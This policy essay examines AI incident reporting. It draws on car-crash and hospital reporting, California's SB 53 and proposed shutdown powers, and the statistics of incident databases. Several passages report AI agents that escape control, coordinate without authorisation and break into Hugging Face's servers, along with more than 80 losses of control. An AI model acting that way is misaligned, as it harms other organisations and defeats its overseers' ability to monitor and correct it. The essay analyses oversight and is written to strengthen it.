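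The data are much less useful for comparing companies. NHTSA warns that several companies may report the same crash, because a car's manufacturer and its operator can both be required to file. Companies also learn of crashes in different ways. Teslas send data to the manufacturer automatically, whereas another carmaker may hear about a crash only when a customer complains. The order also does not require companies to report how many miles vehicles drive with the system on. If one company reports 270 crashes in 2 billion miles and another reports 10 in 20 million, the second looks far safer in a table of reports but has almost four times the crash rate.

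AI incident reports would have the same problem. OpenAI may report more escapes than a competitor because its agents escape more often, it runs more agents, or it monitors them better. A regulator could start to separate these explanations by asking each developer how many agent sessions it ran and what share of them it monitored.

Companies can also leave the most important fact out of a report. In October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had just hit, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA did not mention the dragging. The company later paid the agency a $1.5 million penalty and paid $500,000 to settle a criminal case over a false report. The omission came to light partly because there was video of the crash. When an AI agent escapes inside a company's own network, outsiders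 may have no evidence against which to check the company's account.

NHTSA narrowed the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report serious crashes. They no longer have to report a crash involving driver assistance merely because a vehicle needed towing. They must report minor crashes of automated vehicles only if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000. The Department of Transportation said it was removing unnecessary and duplicate reports and helping American companies innovate.

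The first reason is sensible, because investigators learn little from a scraped bumper and a report written after one day often needs correcting. But there was also political pressure. Reuters reported in December 2024 that Donald Trump's transition team wanted to abolish the order. Tesla opposed the order and accounted for 40 of the 45 fatal crashes in the data up to that October, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, was advising Trump. The government made a much milder change than the transition team had proposed, keeping the order and the duty to report deaths. But it removed from the reporting requirement a class of crashes that might have helped investigators find faults before anyone was injured.

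### What came before official action

Filed reports played little visible part in the main government responses to AI incidents in 2026. Around the new year, women complained publicly that users had altered their photographs with Grok, and journalists reported on the complaints. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted the social network X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, followed on 14 January and the European Commission on 26 January. They could act quickly because Grok had posted many of the images on X, where anyone could see them.

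In July, too, the victim was the first to disclose the incident. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, and OpenAI published its own disclosure within days. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed incidents of their own, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website, which OpenAI had not disclosed. Fifteen US states told OpenAI to preserve documents, and Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena.

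After these events, Governor Gavin Newsom issued a September order telling California's agencies to recommend stronger AI safety laws, including a way to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable. CalMatters' account of the order also mentions an Anthropic researcher who resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone, and the company's chief executive's call for slower development. Newsom had vetoed some of the same measures in 2024, and he is likely to run for president in 2028, so public alarm may have influenced him as much as the technical evidence. No one has said that he learned of any of the events in that account through an SB 53 report.

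The Federal Trade Commission has not explained what prompted its inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. An official confirmed the inquiry to Reuters at the end of September, but Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. If Axios is right, that disclosure can't have prompted the inquiry.

Bonta obtained the most information by demanding it. OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control to his office, more than outside researchers had found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). California complains that OpenAI still gave little detail about these cases and obstructed the investigation. The figure does not mean that agents carried out 80 successful attacks, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* notes.

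The attorney general sued under California's public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, so he did not need SB 53. Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, describes the Unfair Competition Law as a law against unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices. The attorney general is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If a court counted 80 violations by each, the total would be $400,000, which would be negligible for OpenAI. A court might count violations differently, but an order to change how the company tests its models would probably affect it more than the penalties.

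Among these cases, the Tesla investigation is the clearest example of filed reports preceding official action. It concerned a pattern across several crashes, whereas the Grok images and the Hugging Face intrusion were conspicuous enough for victims and journalists to expose. This suggests that reporting duties are most useful when the people who see the events consider them minor or unrelated to each other. Officials may also have used confidential AI reports to fix problems quietly, in which case the public record would understate the reports' value.

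### California's plan for more reports

The November recommendations would greatly expand the information California's government receives and its powers to act. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, they would make more incidents reportable and shorten the deadline for reporting critical ones from 15 days to 48 hours. They would also extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. SB 53 protects only employees whose work involves the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices an escape may not be protected.

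Shortening the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours would not by itself have made a difference to the July intrusion. OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public the next day, within either deadline. The change would matter more if the reporting threshold were also lowered. If OpenAI had been required to report the unauthorised communication between agents that its staff found on 27 June, a 15-day deadline would have let it wait until 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face's servers. Under a 48-hour deadline, the state would have known by 29 June, ten days before the earliest of the agents' actions that Hugging Face later reconstructed.

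The state could then have asked questions, but it had no power to stop the tests. The recommendations would give it that power. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials could order a company to halt a model immediately if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. The company could challenge the order in court, and the state would have to use the least restrictive measure that worked. After each shutdown, the Office of Emergency Services would investigate and update its safety guidance.

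The June evidence might not have met that standard, since OpenAI's own responders thought the test could safely continue. Inspectors with the right to ask for logs might have been more useful at that stage. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says the plan would require independent testing throughout training, development and release, which could provide something close to such inspections. None of the plan is binding until the legislature, which returns to Sacramento on 7 December, passes a law.

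### Objections to a lower threshold

Industry groups opposed even the present law, SB 53. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, complained in 2025 that it would make developers prepare for "hypothetical risks" instead of dealing with demonstrable harm. That argument is much weaker now that agents from several companies have broken into real systems within a year. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, warned that the law's approach could strengthen the largest companies. But the duty to report incidents applies only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so most start-ups are exempt from it.

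A vague definition is a more serious problem. If "loss of control" covered any agent that exceeded its instructions, companies might send the state every moderate alert from their monitors. OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents alone raised about seven such alerts a day. A small team could read the more than 80 cases that OpenAI described to Bonta.

OpenAI has suggested wording that would help to separate the two. According to Chen, it wants the law to require monitoring for conduct that could bypass another company's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The word "could" would include near misses. But as Chen reports it, the proposal would require companies to monitor, not to report, and would cover only threats to other companies. It might not have covered agents that passed messages on an internal server in June. A better rule would also list the internal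 behaviours that OpenAI now tells its staff to escalate, such as unauthorised coordination between agents.

Companies also have a legal reason to fear reporting more. SB 53 allows the attorney general to pass incident reports to other parts of government, and his lawsuit already cites incidents that OpenAI chose to make public. This may lead companies to look less hard for near misses or describe them as blandly as possible. Legislators could promise not to use prompt, honest reports as evidence for fines, much as the FAA does for pilots, while keeping penalties for concealment. That would make it harder to punish a reckless company that reports on time, so the promise should not cover incidents that injure people or involve breaking into someone else's systems.

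*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the foreign-policy think tank Carnegie Endowment, supports SB 53's general approach. Under the approach it favours, companies would be trusted to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government would have the means to check their claims. The report advises California to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents and to build up the organisations that can test and assess models. It also argues that early choices, including how officials triage incident information, will shape how the state manages AI risk for years.

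Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public, and its annual summary will cover only the incidents it has reviewed. If staff are busy, a report from someone outside the companies could go unread and never appear in the published figures. Hugging Face's account of an intrusion by an unknown agent would have been a public report. The office could reduce the risk by at least skimming every public report, and by publishing how many reports it received and how many it reviewed.

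## What incident counts can show

If California publishes how many incident reports it receives, people will be tempted to read a higher figure in the second year as a sign that AI has become more dangerous. That may be right, but the figure would also rise if more people used AI, if journalists covered it more, or if companies got better at noticing and reporting their failures. Any such count is the product of three quantities:

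count = uses of AI × incidents per use × share of incidents recorded.

An incident count depends on how much people use AI, how many incidents occur per use, and what share of incidents is recorded. Only incidents per use measures how dangerous each use is. The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55 per cent, according to RockCyber, a cybersecurity site that credits Stanford University's AI Index. If people used AI 20 per cent more in 2025 and the editors recorded a 30 per cent larger share of incidents, that would explain the whole rise (1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56) with no change in incidents per use. If use doubled and the share stayed the same, incidents per use fell by about 22 per cent.

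### How an event becomes an entry

Most of the totals people quote come from three public sources: AIID, the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor and the AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The table draws on Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026), the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* and MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026).

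| | AIID | OECD monitor | MIT tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | News articles, court filings and other public documents; anyone may submit them | News articles from Event Registry, a service that processes over 150,000 a day | AIID's entries |
| Inclusion rule | A specific event, an identifiable AI system that helped to cause it, harm or near harm, and adequate evidence | Actual harm (an "incident") or plausible future harm (a "hazard") | Same as AIID |
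| Duplicates | Editors add later reports to the existing entry | Software merges similar events, but coverage after four days may create a new entry | Same as AIID |
| Who classifies | Human editors | Language models | Language models |

How a database treats duplicates matters most for long-running stories. The July intrusion at Hugging Face, for example, was in the news again when OpenAI published its report in August and when California sued in November. Under AIID's rules, all of this coverage belongs to one incident, because a later lawsuit or investigation is not a new event. The OECD's software gathers articles for only four days, so it could list the August and November coverage as second and third entries unless it matched them to the first.

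AIID's editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. They normally exclude routine downtime and model errors that stay inside testing. They put hazards that have not yet led to an event on a separate list of "issues". *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed that list after a backlog built up of submissions that failed the incident criteria. It also introduced "variants", for systems that cause many similar incidents. Whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many is still an open problem, according to Sidhu and colleagues.

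The MIT tracker uses language models to sort AIID's entries by cause, type of risk and severity, and adds no incidents of its own. This sorting is useful, but even people disagree about severity. In MIT's pilot study, two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research rated the same ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After the researchers improved its instructions, one model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched or exceeded the reviewers' agreement on every classification, but the researchers tested those instructions on the same ten incidents they had used to improve them. A chart of "severe" incidents is therefore less reliable than a chart of all incidents.

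### Why the totals differ

*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that AIID's editors added 148 incidents from May to July 2026, or about 49 a month. That brought the numbering to 1,618. This pace can't be compared directly with the 362 incidents of 2025, because editors sometimes add an event long after it happened. For the same reason, the total for a recent year may keep growing.

The OECD's monitor is much larger, with over 14,000 entries according to Globaia's *Real-world incident record*. The OECD's description gives two daily rates for incidents and hazards, around 10 in one place and an average of 30 in another, or about 300 and 900 a month. Even the lower rate is about six times AIID's recent pace. A large gap is expected, since the OECD includes hazards, searches the news automatically and may split one story into several entries.

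MIT's *How is AI harming us?* gives the tracker's total as 1,600. This is close to AIID's total because both count the same incidents, so the two totals are not independent evidence of a trend.

People also confuse incidents with the reports about them. In 2024 AIID had over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports, or about four reports per incident, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). Globaia says AIID has over 5,000 entries, which is about three times the editors' own numbering and may be a count of reports.

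### Telling the explanations apart

Growth in use is the simplest factor to correct for if someone has measured use, because dividing incidents by uses gives a rate. But no public source measures all use of AI, and even regulators who collect crash reports on automated cars lack the mileage data they need to calculate a rate.

Comparing minor incidents with events that people would report in any year, such as deaths, helps show whether reporting has changed. If reports of minor incidents double while reported deaths stay level, better reporting or more press interest is a likelier explanation than greater danger. This test is weak when deaths are few or when nobody can tell whether AI contributed to them.

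A change in who submits reports can affect incident counts as much as a change in press coverage. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that four named people had submitted about half of the 657 incidents in AIID in May 2024, including 149 submitted by Daniel Atherton. If one of them took a year off, that year's count could fall noticeably even if just as many incidents occurred.

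Press attention also moves between subjects. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorted coverage into 14 themes and found that some grew as a share of coverage, some shrank, and others came and went. MIT reports that image, voice and video generators now account for around half of AIID's incidents, while the share due to systems that lacked capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. The number of such failures can rise even as their share falls. If they went from 60 out of 100 incidents to 120 out of 360, their number would double while their share dropped from 60 to 33 per cent.

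Comparing two databases can give a rough estimate of how many incidents both miss. Suppose one lists 300 incidents, another lists 900, and 90 appear in both. The first then contains 10 per cent of the incidents in the second. If the two collect incidents independently, the first should also contain about 10 per cent of all incidents, which suggests a total of about 3,000. But AIID and the OECD both rely heavily on the news, so both are likely to include well-known incidents and miss obscure ones. This would increase the overlap and make the estimated total too low.

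One way to check a changed classification rule is to apply it to old cases. The OECD switched to classifying entries with language models in November 2024 and has been reclassifying its earlier entries the same way. Until it finishes, comparing months before and after the switch mixes two methods.

### Hospitals that report more

Data from English hospitals can directly test whether a high incident count means that a hospital is dangerous. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) analysed 5.9 million reports that acute hospitals sent to the national reporting system between 2003 and 2013. Hospitals filed about 67,000 of them from 2003 to 2005, and the annual number later passed a million. Most of that growth must come from the spread of reporting, as with pilots' reports to NASA, because it is implausible that hospitals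 became so much more dangerous in a decade.

To compare hospitals with one another, Howell and colleagues used the 399,751 reports from 2011. The median hospital trust (an organisation that runs one or more hospitals) filed 5.87 reports per 100 admissions. They compared each trust's reporting rate with three outcomes:

- Deaths in hospital or within 30 days of discharge, relative to the number expected for patients of that age and illness. The correlation with reporting was −0.01, which is practically zero.
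- Patients' ratings of their care in a national survey. The correlation was 0.09, which could easily be due to chance.
- Legal claims per hospital bed. The correlation was −0.15, and this too was within the range of chance.

According to the paper's summary, trusts with more reports faced significantly fewer claims, but the paper's tables do not support this. The link was even weaker after adjustment for staffing and other factors. Trusts that reported more *harm* faced more claims, perhaps because staff write up an injury when they expect a lawsuit.

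So trusts that reported more were neither safer nor less safe on these measures. But reporting rates were higher where staff said their employer encouraged reports and kept them confidential, and lower where they said it punished people involved in incidents. These correlations were modest, the strongest being 0.26.

A correlation near zero could result from two effects that cancel out. Dangerous hospitals have more incidents to report, but well-run hospitals may report a larger share of theirs. Deaths are also an imperfect measure of safety, because most patients who die in hospital do not die of mistakes. Still, a regulator who ranked trusts by their incident reports would have learned almost nothing about their death rates.

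Howell and colleagues cite a likely reason: an earlier study of patients' case notes found that the system captured only about 5 per cent of the errors that harmed patients. When so few errors are reported, small differences in the share reported can outweigh differences in safety. A hospital with 1,000 harmful errors that reports 5 per cent of them files 50 reports. One with 500 harmful errors that reports 15 per cent files 75, and looks worse although it had half as many harmful errors.

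### Harm without an event

Some harms never produce an event to count. Gomez and colleagues call these "standing conditions", which are continuing, low-severity harms across a large population with no clear beginning or end. Their examples are gradual manipulation and the psychological effects of talking to chatbots.

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is 560,000 people. The estimate does not show that ChatGPT caused or worsened their symptoms, since many people with these illnesses would use a popular product anyway. But if the rate rose by 10 per cent, to 0.077 per cent, another 56,000 people would show such signs each week, and this could happen without any single conversation crossing a reporting threshold.

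This pattern barely affects a count of incidents. Gomez and colleagues match all of it to one AIID entry, number 1253, just as a single entry covers all the sexualised images that people made with Grok. Ordinary escalation rules work no better, because the harm is always present and always international. A rule triggered by its presence would always be active, and officials would soon ignore it.

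Gomez and colleagues propose watching the rate instead, as banks do with fraud. A bank expects some fraud every month and escalates when losses exceed a set tolerance. For AI, they recommend that developers first agree on categories of harm, then measure them continuously, and only then set tolerances. Developers are far from completing the first step. Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential", roughly the risk that a conversation undermines someone's judgement. It found severe cases in fewer than one in 1,000 interactions, and the share grew between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic's figure counts interactions and OpenAI's counts weekly users, so nobody can add them together or use them to tell which product does more harm.

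### Setting a tolerance

A tolerance needs a baseline *b*, a permitted deviation *d* and a time window of *w* weeks. It is breached when the measured rate stays above

*b* × (1 + *d*)

for *w* weeks in a row. With a baseline of 0.07 per cent, a deviation of 10 per cent and a window of four weeks, a company would have to act after four consecutive weeks above 0.077 per cent. It might have to check the measurement within days, tell the regulator, and undo any recent change to the model that could explain the rise.

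The four-week window reduces the risk of a false alarm. If the company examines a random sample of 100,000 users a week, it expects to flag about 70, but chance alone would push the figure above 77 in nearly one week in five. The probability of this happening by chance four weeks in a row is less than 1 in 500. With a weekly sample of a million, chance alone would push the figure above the equivalent threshold in well under 1 per cent of weeks.

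A larger sample can't correct a change in the classifier, the software that decides which users show signs of illness. Let *p* be the true rate, *s* the share of real cases that the classifier catches and *f* the share of other users whom it wrongly flags. The measured rate is

*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

Suppose 0.05 per cent of users are ill, and the classifier catches 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.03 per cent of everyone else. The measured rate is 0.07 per cent. If an update makes the classifier wrongly flag one more user in every 10,000, the measured rate rises to 0.08 per cent and breaches the tolerance, although nobody's health has changed. An update that missed more real cases could hide a true rise. The company should run both versions of the classifier on the same conversations for several weeks and restate the baseline.

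The overall rate can also rise because the mix of users changes. If 90 per cent of users have a rate of 0.06 per cent and the other 10 per cent, a more vulnerable group, have a rate of 0.16 per cent, the overall rate is 0.07 per cent. If the vulnerable group grows to 20 per cent of users, the overall rate becomes 0.08 per cent, even though neither group's rate has changed. The rise still matters, because a company that attracts more vulnerable users may need stronger safeguards, but it calls for a different response from a fault in the model. Gomez and colleagues note that developers already estimate users' ages and look for signs of mental-health risk, so they could report the rate for each group.

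The baseline is the easiest part to abuse. A company could measure it during an unusually bad month, or reset it so often that a slow rise never counts. If the rate grows by 2 per cent a month and the company resets the baseline every quarter, each quarter's rise is about 6 per cent and stays within the tolerance, even though the rate is 61 per cent higher after two years. NASA's engineers came to accept worsening O-ring damage in a similar way, because they judged each damaged ring against the last one they had accepted. A regulator should therefore fix the baseline, and any change to it should require the regulator's approval.

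Measuring against a baseline, even an honest one, means treating the present level of harm as normal. If 560,000 people a week is already too many, a limit on increases will never reveal it. Gomez and colleagues also allow for thresholds in particular categories of harm. A fixed ceiling of that kind would solve the problem if officials could agree on the number, but they would first need regular figures. Gomez and colleagues describe the existing disclosures as snapshots, and one snapshot cannot show whether a rate is rising.

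### What a regulator needs besides the count

Regulators who want to compare developers, or one year with the next, need a denominator, a stable definition and a known reporting rate. The first and last enter the calculation directly:

incidents per use = reported incidents / (uses × reporting rate).

Suppose developer A reports 80 escapes by its agents in 10 million sessions, and developer B reports 30 in one million. If A reports 40 per cent of its escapes and B reports 90 per cent, the true rates are 20 per million sessions for A and about 33 for B, so A has the lower rate even though it reported more escapes.

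The denominator is the easiest to obtain because developers already know how many sessions they run. A stable definition is harder to maintain. AIID's editors date each version of their guide, and Atherton and McGregor warn that merging duplicate records can change a company's total even when no new incident has occurred. A regulator that changes its definition should count incidents under both the old and new definitions for at least a year.

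The reporting rate is the hardest to measure, because a regulator can't learn it from the reports. Someone has to look for incidents independently, as researchers did when they read English patients' case notes. For AI, inspectors could examine a random sample of logs, concentrating on risky kinds of work because escapes are rare. They could then check how many of the incidents they found had been reported. If they could only narrow A's reporting rate to between 20 and 60 per cent, its true escape rate would be between 13 and 40 per million. B's rate of 33 per million falls inside that range, so the regulator could not yet tell which developer's agents escape more often.
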